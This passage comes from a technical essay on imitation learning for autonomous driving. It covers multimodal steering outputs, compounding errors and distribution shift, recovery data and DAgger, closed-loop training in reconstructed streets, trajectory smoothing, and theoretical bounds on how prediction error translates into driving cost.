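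*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the new candidates with the previous plan. Its planner converts both to the same coordinates, since the car has moved, and then finds the candidate closest to the old plan by Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. It combines this candidate with information from the previous step, generates a new set of paths and picks the one with the highest score. In closed-loop tests on 220 simulated routes, adding the method to an existing planner, SparseDrive, raised the share of successful routes from 16.7% to 18.1% and the driving score from 44.5 to 47.9. The gains are modest, and consistency may not explain all of them because the method also included training against noisy perception. Following an old plan too closely could also be dangerous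 when a pedestrian steps out.

Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, changed only the training. They summarised each expert path by five numbers for its shape, speed and acceleration, and tracked these over time with five filters, one each for cruising, turning, slowing down, avoiding something and recovering. They used a weighted combination of the filters to produce smoother paths as extra training targets. On 100 simulated routes of about 300 metres, the driving score rose from 58.7 to 75.1 and collisions fell from 5.1 to 1.9 per kilometre. The predicted paths also varied less in curvature from frame to frame. However, the model still outputs a single path, and its five "modes" describe phases of one drive rather than alternative ways around an obstacle, so it can still average a path to the left with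 one to the right.

A planner's individual plans can score better while its successive plans become less consistent. When Rao and colleagues added simulated scenes to the training data of one version of their planner, its overall score on a harder NAVSIM test rose from 50.8 to 56.1. On the part of the test with rendered follow-up scenes, its rating for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. They trained the planner by scoring each candidate plan separately, so nothing in the training discouraged switching between plans.

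### Four kinds of steering on a gravel road

Baliesnyi, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, compared these outputs on a real car at the University of Tartu. All the models used NVIDIA's PilotNet design, with small changes to fit each kind of output, and were trained on 460 kilometres of human driving on Estonian rally roads, mostly gravel. The team tested them in both directions on a narrow 4.3-kilometre section that was not in the training data. The models controlled only the steering, while the car's speed was set to 80% of a human driver's, up to 40 km/h. A safety driver intervened when the car seemed in danger. Each model drove the route four times, and the team discarded the worst of the four runs to allow for unusual weather and differences between safety drivers.

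They also counted swerves towards side roads at three places where averaging seemed likely, and scored a slight swerve as half. The last two columns show how fast the steering typically changed in the model's commands and at the front wheels, respectively.

| Output | Interventions in three runs | Swerve rate | Commands | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 5 | 89% | 49°/s | 28°/s |
| Energy-based, 512 candidates | 7 | 44% | 166°/s | 32°/s |
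| Classification, 512 bins | 9 | 44% | 211°/s | 46°/s |
| Mixture of five bell curves | 11 | 33% | 35°/s | 26°/s |

The regression network swerved most often, as averaging would suggest, but needed the fewest interventions. The swerves were small because the training data contained few turns into side roads. The network was also trained on absolute error, so a few unusual turns should barely change its predictions. Baliesnyi and colleagues conclude that road-following has too few places with several possible actions for the other outputs to be worthwhile, and that assuming a single answer helps a network learn to follow ordinary road from limited data.

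The ranking is uncertain. Classification needed one, seven and one interventions in its three runs. If regression and the mixture were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. A simulator built from real recordings also favoured regression, which had no crashes in three runs, while the mixture had nine. But the team used the recording whose results agreed best with the road tests, which weakens this evidence.

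The wheels moved far less abruptly than the energy-based and classification models commanded, because the steering motor could not keep up. This makes the ride smoother for passengers, but a car's hardware can therefore average rapid left and right commands even when the software does not. The team tried to smooth the energy-based model's commands by penalising differences between its energies on successive frames. The commands became smoother, but the wheels' movement did not, and interventions rose from 7 to 10.

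### Path-scoring and diffusion planners

Several good options should be more common in the busier scenes that current planners handle, but each recording shows only what one driver did. Some methods therefore train only the candidate closest to the recorded path, so the others can differ from it but have no target. Rao and colleagues instead bent and stretched each recorded path, simulated the results among the recorded traffic, and kept up to 32 distinct paths that scored at least 95. They then matched these to different candidates during training. In 55% of the scenes where they found such paths, at least one scored higher than the human driver's path.

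On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, choosing among the planner's 64 initial paths gave an average score of 36.9 out of 100 over 345 episodes. The score covers both route completion and driving quality. Refining all 64 paths with a diffusion model before choosing raised it to 44.0, and adding more training data raised it to 46.7, the best of the planners compared. On the most difficult episodes, however, refinement slightly lowered the score. The best version scored 95.6 on NAVSIM but completed only 56% of the route on average in HUGSIM.

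These results compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the benefit of keeping modes separate. Song and colleagues report a closer comparison between the planner VAD, which predicts one path, and a version of VAD that predicts several. The number of successful routes rose from 33 of 220 (15.0%) to 35 (15.9%).

### Do the modes explain the success?

Pan and colleagues doubt that multimodality explains why diffusion and flow policies often do well. Averaging 64 sampled actions hardly hurt performance. In situations that looked ambiguous, such as when a robot could push a block from either side, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. The researchers also recorded new training data from a deterministic policy, so that the expert had only one answer in each situation. Flow matching still beat regression on the tool-hanging task, by 72% to 64%. The gap had been wider with the original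 human data, at 78% to 58%, so variety among the human demonstrations may explain part of flow matching's advantage, but not all of it.

The team then built a two-step policy that uses no randomness when it runs. The first step predicts an action by ordinary regression, and the second, trained on recorded actions with a little noise added, corrects that prediction. On a set of ten long robot tasks, the policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression. It cannot represent two modes, so it would still steer straight ahead at an island that drivers pass equally often on either side. Its success is more evidence that such places are rare in the benchmarks, as they were in the Tartu test. The three kinds of policy also had about the same validation error, so comparing their errors would not have shown which one to use.

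Pan and colleagues suggest that conflicting actions are rare in the data because observations are so detailed that two are seldom alike. A regression network can then learn "left" for some views and "right" for others, with a sharp change in between. If this carries over to driving, a regression network might steer to one side of the island instead of averaging the two actions. The side might depend on an irrelevant detail, such as a shadow, and change when the shadow moves.

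## How small errors carry the car away from its training data

A model can also fail on an empty road where every good driver would do the same thing. Its small steering errors can carry the car to positions that the expert seldom occupied. This causes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training and test data. Some shifts have outside causes, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. The model's own steering causes this one, so it can happen on the same road and in the same weather as the recordings.

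Bojarski and colleagues warned in 2016 that a network trained only on ordinary human driving would slowly drift off the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of ways to improve driving models after imitation learning, still gives accumulating errors and the scarcity of recovery examples as reasons why imitation is not enough.

### A correction with the wrong sign

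Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second along a straight lane. Let y be its distance to the right of the lane centre in metres, h its heading error in radians (positive to the right), and c the curvature it steers, per metre. For small angles,

y′ = 20h and h′ = 20c

where the prime means the rate of change per second. A heading error of 0.01 radians, for example, moves the car sideways at 20 centimetres per second. The expert and a learned model follow these rules:

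- expert: c = −0.001y − 0.063h
- learned model: c = +0.001y − 0.063h

The expert and the learned model both have the second term, which straightens the car. The first term steers the expert back to the centre but steers the learned model away from it.

If the expert stays about 0.05 metres from the centre, the two rules differ by 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per metre. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, that is 0.00028 radians, or 0.016°, at the front wheels. The resulting MSE is about 0.00026 squared degrees. The three invented models on the gentle bend had an MSE of 1, almost 4,000 times as large.

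To see where the car goes, combine the two equations into y″ = 400c and replace h with y′/20:

- expert: y″ + 1.26y′ + 0.4y = 0
- learned model: y″ + 1.26y′ − 0.4y = 0

Trying solutions of the form e^(rt) gives r² + 1.26r + 0.4 = 0 for the expert. Both roots have a real part of −0.63, so any offset dies away. For the learned model the roots are −1.523 and +0.263, and the positive one makes the offset double about every 2.6 seconds. A car that starts 5 centimetres to the right, pointing straight ahead, follows

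y(t) = 0.0426e^(0.263t) + 0.0074e^(−1.523t)

| Time | Offset, expert | Offset, learned model | Learned model's steering error at its own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 cm | 5 cm | 0.016° |
| 5 s | 0.9 cm | 16 cm | 0.05° |
| 10 s | under 0.1 cm | 59 cm | 0.19° |
| 11.2 s | under 0.1 cm | 80 cm | 0.26° |

A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it starts to leave the lane after about 11 seconds. Even then, its steering angle differs by only a quarter of a degree from the one the expert would choose in the same place.

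The fault barely shows in the validation data. No driver holds the wheel perfectly still, so suppose the expert's steering jitters at random by about 0.1° from frame to frame, at 30 frames per second. In this lane, that jitter alone would make the expert wander by about 5 centimetres. No model can predict the jitter, so even a perfect copy of the expert's rule has an MSE of 0.01. The model with the wrong sign has an MSE of 0.01026, which is 2.6% higher. In the steering experiment by Cervera and colleagues, retraining the same network typically changed its MSE by about 16%. Half a metre from the centre, the squared difference between the two rules would be 100 times as large as at 5 centimetres, but the validation set has practically no frames from there.

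This doesn't show that such a fault is likely. A program that could measure y directly could learn the right sign from a few thousand frames. A camera network, however, has to detect a 5-centimetre offset from pixels, and doing so lowers its error by 2.6%.

### The same error as a bias and as jitter

A model with the right sign can also end up far from the centre if its errors all point the same way, as Model C's did on the gentle bend. If the expert's rule has a constant error of 0.1° to the right, the car drifts right only until the correction for its offset cancels the error. An angle of 0.1° corresponds to a curvature of 0.00062 per metre, so the car settles where 0.001y = 0.00062, or 62 centimetres to the right of the centre. A constant error of 0.13° would push it over the line. An error of 0.1° that alternates between left and right adds just as much to the MSE but moves the car by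 less than a tenth of a millimetre.

A developer could tell these two apart by averaging their signed errors, which gives 0.1° for one and zero for the other. This check is useful, but it would miss the wrong-sign model, whose errors also average zero because the expert is left of the centre about as often as right.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found a bias of this kind in the speed of a real planner. The planner predicts a path over several seconds, but the car follows only the first half-second or so before planning again. The researchers kept the camera images fixed, varied the speed given to the planner, and measured how much the speed at the start of its plan exceeded that input. They tested the planner as released, after further training on local human driving, and then after reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score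 rated complete plans for safety, progress and comfort, without carrying them out.

| Training | Speed bias | Offline score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.18 m/s | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Plus imitation | 0.64 m/s | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Plus reinforcement on the offline score | 0.70 m/s | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |

A speed bias of 0.64 metres per second is small in a single plan, but it can accumulate because each new plan starts from the speed the last one produced. If the bias were the same at every speed, seven plans in under four seconds would add about 16 km/h. The offline score was almost insensitive to this bias, changing by less than 0.001 on average when the team made the first segment of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster. The closed-loop test had only 90 events of four seconds each, and the team chose half of them because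 the released planner had failed there offline, so the percentages do not describe ordinary driving.

### Adding examples of recovery

Recovery data are training examples that show how to return to the lane after leaving the expert's usual path. The NVIDIA team of 2016 collected theirs with three cameras behind the car's windscreen. The left and right cameras filmed the road roughly as it would look from a car too far to one side. The team also warped the images to imitate other shifts and rotations, with a typical size twice what they had measured in human drivers. They replaced the recorded steering command with one that would bring the car back to the right position and heading within two seconds. In the lane-keeping example, a car half a metre to the right could do this by steering about 0.2° to the left for one second and 0.2° to the right for the next.

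This method only requires the driver to drive normally. But the warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. Bojarski and colleagues report that the distortions did little harm in training. The corrected command also comes from the developers' idea of a good recovery, not from a driver's actions, so it may be wrong if there is a cyclist alongside. The cameras also don't provide examples of recovering from the wrong speed.

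Waymo's ChauffeurNet avoided the image problem by taking as input a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and boxes for other road users instead of raw camera images. Software can easily redraw such a drawing for a different position. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) still found imitation insufficient with 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. The model would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to pass.

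ChauffeurNet altered recorded paths by moving the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turning it by up to 60°. It then fitted a smooth path from the original start through the new point to the original end, so the second half showed a return to the expert's path. Some of these invented paths ran off the road or into other cars. They were kept because training included penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, which required bad examples. Each invented example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the model would not learn to swerve. The resulting model drove a real car, but it depends on a separate perception system to produce the top-down drawing it takes as input, and any object that system misses is missing from the drawing too.

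A third way is to have software add small random errors to the expert driver's steering. The driver corrects them, so the recordings contain real recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) sets the size of the noise to match the trained policy's errors, so that the expert encounters roughly the situations the policy will get into. When people taught a robot to pick objects out of clutter, this improved its performance by 62% on average over ordinary behaviour cloning.

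In the lane-keeping example, noise that widened the expert's wandering from 5 to 25 centimetres would raise the error caused by the wrong sign from 0.00026 to 0.0064 squared degrees. That is large enough to notice beside the 0.01 from jitter, provided the recording stores the driver's own command without the added noise. A validation set with such data would also be more informative. However, the driver would have to keep correcting for deliberately added steering noise, which few people would want to do in traffic.

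### Asking the expert about the model's mistakes

All three methods require developers to guess which mistakes the model will make. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the model make them and then asks the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
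2. The policy drives and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over for a random share of the steps so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. In the lane-keeping example, the first rollout of the wrong-sign model would produce hundreds of frames between 5 and 80 centimetres from the lane centre, each labelled with a command to steer back.

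Ross and colleagues tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a simple linear function of the colours in a small image. Training on more laps by the expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never fell after 15.

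The same happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on its play often got stuck right up against one, and more of the same data did not help. Policies trained with DAgger reached these positions during training, the expert labelled them with the right action, and the policies learned to get out. The best policy covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, where a complete stage was about 4,200 to 4,300. These are games with simple policies, but they isolate the cause well because the improvement came from where the data was collected rather than how much there was.

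The procedure is awkward on a real road because a half-trained policy has to drive, and a person has to say how they would steer a car that is not responding to them. Laskey and colleagues measured the first problem in simulated robots. The noise they added reduced the expert's task score by 5% during training, while DAgger ran policies that scored 80% below the expert. Ross and colleagues also proved limits on the harm from a policy's errors, and these limits depend on how well the expert could recover from the errors.

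### Closed-loop training in reconstructed streets

Simulators built from real recordings have reduced both problems. Software reconstructs the street in three dimensions from a drive's camera images and renders what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. A policy can then make mistakes without hurting anyone, and a program with access to the exact position of every object can act as the teacher.

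In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether rendered images alone make driving models less accurate. On the recorded path, three planners predicted the human's path about as accurately from rendered images as from real ones. When one of them, UniAD, drove the car, its error grew much larger the further ahead it predicted. This suggests that the shift caused by the car's own motion is responsible, though image quality may also play a part, because the renderings get worse away from the recorded path. The team considers them realistic up to about 0.6 metres to the side of that path. The car in the lane-keeping example passes that point about a second before it starts to leave the lane.

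They then let existing planners drive in the simulator while randomly rotating, stretching and disturbing their plans, and dropped rollouts that strayed too far or scored too badly. They used the remaining data to train two additions to the original planner. An adapter proposes corrections to the planner's plan, and a value model estimates how well each corrected plan will turn out over the next 1.25 seconds, based on progress, distance from the route, collisions and excessive speed. The car follows the best of 20 proposals. The table shows the HUGSIM driving score, from 0 to 100.

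| Policy | Streets used in training | New streets | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 | 22.2 | 4.5 |
| UniAD with both additions | 66.4 | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| Separate network imitating the safe simulated drives | 33.6 | 34.6 | 13.5 |

The first two tests had 70 scenes each, but the test with hostile traffic had only ten. Training took about six hours on a server with four graphics cards, not counting scene reconstruction.

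Recovery examples explain only part of these large gains. On new streets, UniAD with the value model scored 60.9 with or without the adapter, so most of the gain there came from estimating consequences. Only imitating the safe simulated drives, which is closer to adding recovery data, led to far worse results. But that test used a different network, so the comparison is loose.

Gao and colleagues measured this more cleanly with the openpilot-based Lao Siji, because they tested the stages of training separately. They ran openpilot in 433 reconstructed scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or got 4 metres or more outside its route, and otherwise the score depended on progress. The model as shipped averaged 0.377. This is an unfair starting point, because the model was built to keep a lane and follow the car in front, and could not turn at junctions. Training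 on human recordings, with the route as an extra input, raised the average to 0.766.

The team then ran five rounds in the style of DAgger. In each round, a policy drove through the training scenes, and the team kept the situations it reached before its first serious mistake. In three of the rounds, a program used a map to draw a path that returned the car to the human driver's position in the lane within two to three seconds. It produced no path if the car was more than 5 metres or 60° off, or if no gentle enough return existed. In the other two rounds, the policy received only penalties for plans that went too close to obstacles or the road edge. The final policy scored 0.907, and the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 91 to about 35.

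Leaving the correction examples out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117, almost as much as the five rounds had added. Leaving out the older remedy, human recordings with an artificially shifted position, lowered it by 0.063 even with all the rollouts in place. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the shifted recordings help because they cover positions around every frame of a drive, while rollouts cover only places an earlier policy reached. Longer training on human recordings produced the lowest displacement error among comparable versions, but also the largest increase in scenes where the car caused a collision or left the road.

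The whole process took about 36 hours on a single graphics card, including one hour for the last training run. The teacher corrected only steering. Failures from leaving the road or the route fell from 56 scenes to 16, while front collisions stayed at 15. Safe following distances depended on openpilot's original estimate of the car ahead and a fixed rule for slowing down. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76. The team also used these 433 scenes to choose between versions, so 0.907 is probably a little optimistic.

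Training on the policy's own states doesn't always require new images. To correct the speed bias, Zhu and colleagues replayed the recorded images but gave the planner the speed and position that its own plans would have produced. Over a few seconds, the car stays close enough to the recorded path that the old images are still usable. They rewarded the planner for how the executed drive turned out and for starting each plan as human drivers do. Closed-loop success rose to 95.2%, and the bias almost vanished. Generating new video for every rollout gave 93.0% success and took 17 seconds of computing per rollout, compared with 0.9 seconds for replaying the recorded images. Replay works for errors in speed, but it would not help a car that drifts sideways for ten seconds, because the images would never show the drift.

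### Paths the controller cannot follow

Some of the gap between offline and closed-loop results arises simply because the car cannot always follow the planned points smoothly. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second should be 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres ahead at half-second intervals, and the planner predicts 5, 10.5, 15 and 20. The average displacement error is only 12.5 centimetres, and the final error is zero. But the points imply speeds of 10, 11, 9 and 10 metres per second, so the car would have to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, brake at 4, and accelerate at 2 again. Its acceleration would change at a rate of 12 metres per second cubed, well above the HUGSIM simulator's comfort limit of 8.37.

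Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that 44% of the points predicted by VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generating model, broke at least one such limit. Most of the violations were in the middle of the path. Their remedy keeps the car's recent positions and the end of the plan fixed and moves the points in between, with no further training. It minimises a weighted sum of three penalties: one for sudden changes between successive steps, one for sharp turns, and one for departing from the original plan. The first penalty adds up the squares of

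pᵢ₊₂ − 2pᵢ₊₁ + pᵢ

which is zero when three successive points p are evenly spaced on a straight line. For the points 5, 10.5 and 15 above, it is −1.

On 34 scenes, the smoothing changed VaVAM's average displacement error by 3 centimetres and raised its driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. UniAD's error increased by 3 centimetres, but its score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in runs that reached the goal (2.0 metres). Completed runs may have had more time to move away from that path, so this doesn't mean that closer imitation is dangerous.

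Part of the improvement comes from how HUGSIM calculates its score, which includes smoothness. On the full set of 185 scenes, VaVAM's score rose from 18.1 to 31.0. The smoothness component rose from 14 to 97 out of 100, while route completion rose only from 40.9% to 45.2% and the collision component from 52 to 54. A second simulator, AlpaSim, does not score comfort, and VaVAM's score there still rose from 11.0 to 24.5. VaVAM caused collisions in 15.2% of scenes, down from 18.0%, but left the road slightly more often. A closed-loop score depends on the controller as well as the planner, since switching to a different controller, without any smoothing, raised the same planner's score from 11.0 to 32.8.

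Lao Siji's results show how the two problems interact. Its speed layer, the software between the planner and the controller, helped at every stage of training:

| Policy | Raw plan sent to the controller | With the speed layer |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 0.245 | 0.377 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.466 | 0.766 |
| After closed-loop training | 0.785 | 0.908 |

The layer alone adds 0.300 to the baseline of 0.466, and closed-loop training alone adds 0.319. Together they add 0.442, less than the sum, so they must fix some of the same failures. The layer makes the path easier to follow and also contains the rule for slowing down behind other cars.

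Smoothing a plan can't correct a bad decision. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the end of the plan where the planner put it, so it can't add a stop that the planner left out. It also doesn't account for other vehicles. With this method, VaVAM gained 36.2 points in HUGSIM's easy scenes but only 1.2 in the hard ones and 2.7 in the extreme ones, where other drivers behave aggressively.

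## When low prediction error limits the harm and when it cannot

In the lane-keeping example, a tiny error with the wrong sign took the car out of its lane, while a larger constant error left it off-centre but still inside. So a small error limits the harm in some loops but not others. Since 2010, researchers have proved several theorems about when it does.

### Counting mistakes

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the horizon. Their theorem treats errors as all-or-nothing: at each step, the policy either takes the expert's action or makes a mistake. Let ε be the probability of a mistake, averaged over all the steps of the expert's runs, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Over a horizon of H steps,

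policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εH²

The proof is short. Write εₜ for the probability of a mistake at step t of an expert run. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the expert would be, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. At worst the policy never recovers and pays 1 for each of the H − t + 1 steps that are left. The extra cost is therefore at most

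Σ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ εₜ = H · εH = εH²

One factor of H counts the opportunities to go wrong, and the other counts how long the consequences can last.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, which is 33 seconds of driving at 30 decisions a second, the limit is 1,000. That is also the total for a policy that fails at every step, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1, ε would have to be one in a million, or one in 324 million for a ten-minute rollout of 18,000 steps.

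A better proof could not lower the worst-case bound, because a policy can reach it. A policy that always gets the first step wrong and copies the expert perfectly in the other 999 has ε = 0.001, and if the first mistake is irreparable, its total loss is the full 1,000. Ross and colleagues describe a milder case, a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Given the correct previous item, it makes one mistake in 1,000 steps on average. When it has to use its own previous output, it averages about 284, because a mistake makes the following outputs wrong too, until another mistake happens to correct them.

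They also proved a much lower limit, uεH, for situations where the expert could recover. Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 10, the numbers above give a limit of 10 instead of 1,000. u is small for a slight drift, which a good driver can correct in a few seconds, but large for a collision, which nobody can undo. However, ε is now the rate of mistakes in the situations the policy itself gets into, which the validation recordings don't contain. This limit applies to DAgger because DAgger gets its labels in those situations.

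### Counting whole runs instead of steps

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points to later theory in which a log loss removes the dependence on the horizon. The log loss for a run is −ln of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. In the simplest case, the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic. A candidate that would depart from a recorded run even once then assigns that run zero probability, so its loss is infinite. Training therefore keeps only the candidates that match every recorded run from start to finish.

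A candidate that departs from the expert in a share p of all runs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of matching n independent recorded runs. With a million candidates and 1,000 runs, the chance that any candidate with p above 1.7% matches every recorded run is less than 4%. The learned policy therefore very probably follows the expert from start to finish in at least 98.3% of runs, and its extra cost is at most 1.7% of the worst possible cost of a run. These figures are the same whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

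The guarantee has demanding conditions, though. The expert's own rule must be among the candidates, the number of candidates must not grow with the length of the runs, and the total penalty for a run must have a fixed upper limit. A network with 250,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, and by this crude count the guarantee would set no useful limit on harm until developers had recorded more than 5.5 million runs. Finer ways of counting require less data, but the policy must still be able to match the expert's actions exactly. This is feasible for words or chess moves, but not for steering angles.

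### Steering angles never match exactly

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve between 0 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. From n exact samples, a learner can predict the curve with an error of only about 1/n. In the worst case, however, the prediction is exactly right with probability zero, so ε = 1 and the limit εH² is useless. Dividing the range of angles into bins makes exact matches possible, but the car then steers at the centre of a bin instead of the expert's angle, and this rounding error affects closed-loop driving as any other steering error does.

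With continuous actions, the harm depends on whether the loop shrinks small errors or enlarges them. Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. The theorems use a strong version of this. Take two copies of the same machine with slightly different starting states and slightly different actions. After t steps,

gap between the states ≤ C·ρᵗ · (initial gap) + Σₖ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · (gap between the actions at step k)

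where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With ρ = 0.9, the bound on a disturbance's effect halves about every seven steps. A machine is open-loop stable if this holds when nobody reacts to its state, and closed-loop stable if it holds with a policy at the controls. A car's position in its lane is not open-loop stable, since with the wheels held straight a small heading error takes it steadily off the road. With a competent driver it is closed-loop stable.

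One might hope that small errors are harmless when the machine is stable on its own and also stable with the expert at the controls. Simchowitz and colleagues proved otherwise. They constructed a family of such machines and assumed that the learner doesn't know which one it has. From n recorded runs, a suitable method can get its prediction error on the expert's states below C₁rₙ, where rₙ shrinks as a power of n. But for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy without memory, there is a machine in the family on which

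expected extra cost ≥ C₂ · min(1.05ᴴ · rₙ, 1/(ML²))

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n or H. L limits how fast the policy's action may change with the state, and M limits how fast that rate may change. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state does not change the result.

At H = 200, which is less than seven seconds at 30 decisions a second, the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. If rₙ falls as 1/√n, offsetting that factor takes about 300 million times as many recordings. A better training method would not help either, because the theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's runs, even one that is given the cost function.

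A large network can change its output abruptly, so its L and M may be large and the cap 1/(ML²) small. With L = 10 and M = 100, the cap is 1/10,000 before multiplying by C₂. The theorem therefore establishes serious harm only for fairly gentle policies, though abrupt ones may still be unsafe.

### A machine with an unknown sign

Simchowitz and colleagues explain the difficulty with a machine whose state is a single number x. With a growth factor of 1.1, it is

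next x = ±1.1x + u

where u is the action. The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know it. The expert does, and can return x to zero in one step. In the recordings, however, x is already zero and the expert does nothing, whichever sign the machine has. Each of the policies in the table therefore matches the recordings perfectly.

| Policy | Next x if the sign is plus | Next x if the sign is minus |
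|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1.1x | −1.1x |
| u = −1.1x | 0 | −2.2x |
| u = +1.1x | 2.2x | 0 |

For a policy u = kx, the larger of the two growth factors is 1.1 + |k|, which is never below 1.1. If a disturbance moves x to 0.001, x grows past 1 in 73 steps with no control, but in only 9 steps with a wrong guess about the sign.

This machine is unstable when left alone, so it doesn't explain why the theorem also holds for stable ones. For that, Simchowitz and colleagues use pairs of machines with two state variables, here called v and w. One such pair is

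- machine A: next v = 1.4v + 0.6w + u₁, next w = −0.6v + 0.2w + u₂
- machine B: next v = −0.9v + 0.6w + u₁, next w = 0.2w + u₂

Without any action, both machines settle at zero. Machine A does so because a positive v pushes w down, and a negative w then pulls v back. In the recordings, the expert applies u₁ = −0.6w, which cancels the 0.6w term. A learner that copies this action also cancels the pull that brings v back. The next v is then (1.4 + a)v in machine A and (−0.9 + a)v in machine B, where a is the learner's response to v. The recordings contain no information about a because v is always zero in them.

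v shrinks in machine A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in machine B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, so even with the best compromise, a = −0.25, v grows by 15% per step in either machine. Doing nothing would have been safe in both, but its validation error would have been high because the expert responds to w. In this example, the instability comes from copying the expert accurately.

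In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action is a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve, and its small error there moves v away from zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on the machine from their theorem. During one training run, the validation loss fell while the rollout cost, the largest deviation in the v direction, rose. A developer who kept training until the validation loss stopped improving would have made the policy worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the machine settles by itself and random actions don't feed the machine's errors back into it. They designed the machine to cause this failure, so the experiment confirms that it can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

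Less simple policies can avoid this failure. In the example with the unknown sign, a policy could apply −1.1x at one step and +1.1x at the next. The wrong action multiplies x by 2.2, but the right one brings it to zero, so the error is gone within two steps. A policy with memory could also infer the sign from the effect of its first action, much as a driver might touch the brake to find out how slippery the road is. In the experiment, diffusion policies did better than ordinary regression even though the expert had only one action in each state, so their advantage there can't have come from representing several good actions.

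If the machine may be unstable without control, memory and randomness are not enough in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some such machines, every method that learns only from expert runs has an extra cost of at least C₂ · min(2ᴴ · rₙ, 1). The proof requires at least 48 state variables for a horizon of 200. The car in the lane-keeping example has two, offset and heading, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

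### When a low error does limit the cost

The clearest good case is a learned policy that is itself closed-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (sum of the prediction errors along the expert's run)

With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30. An average error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps adds up to 1, so the extra cost is at most 30. The factor itself doesn't grow with the horizon.

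This result has two limitations. First, validation on recordings does not test whether the learned loop is stable. Testing that requires analysing the policy together with the car's dynamics, or pushing the car off its path in a simulator to see whether it comes back. Second, the theorem requires a cost function that changes gradually with the car's position, but the harm increases abruptly when the car leaves its lane or hits a wall. The car with the constant steering error had a stable loop, but a slightly larger error would still have put it over the line.

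Spreading out the expert's data also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the expert's own loop is stable, the learned policy is smooth, and the recorded states cover a region without gaps or sudden changes in density. They prove that ordinary behaviour cloning then performs worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the horizon, plus a small term for states near the edge of the region. A smooth policy with the wrong slope can't have a low average error over a wide region, so the fault shows up in validation. The data in the lane-keeping example were too narrow to reveal it. For such concentrated data, the theorem requires a lower prediction error.

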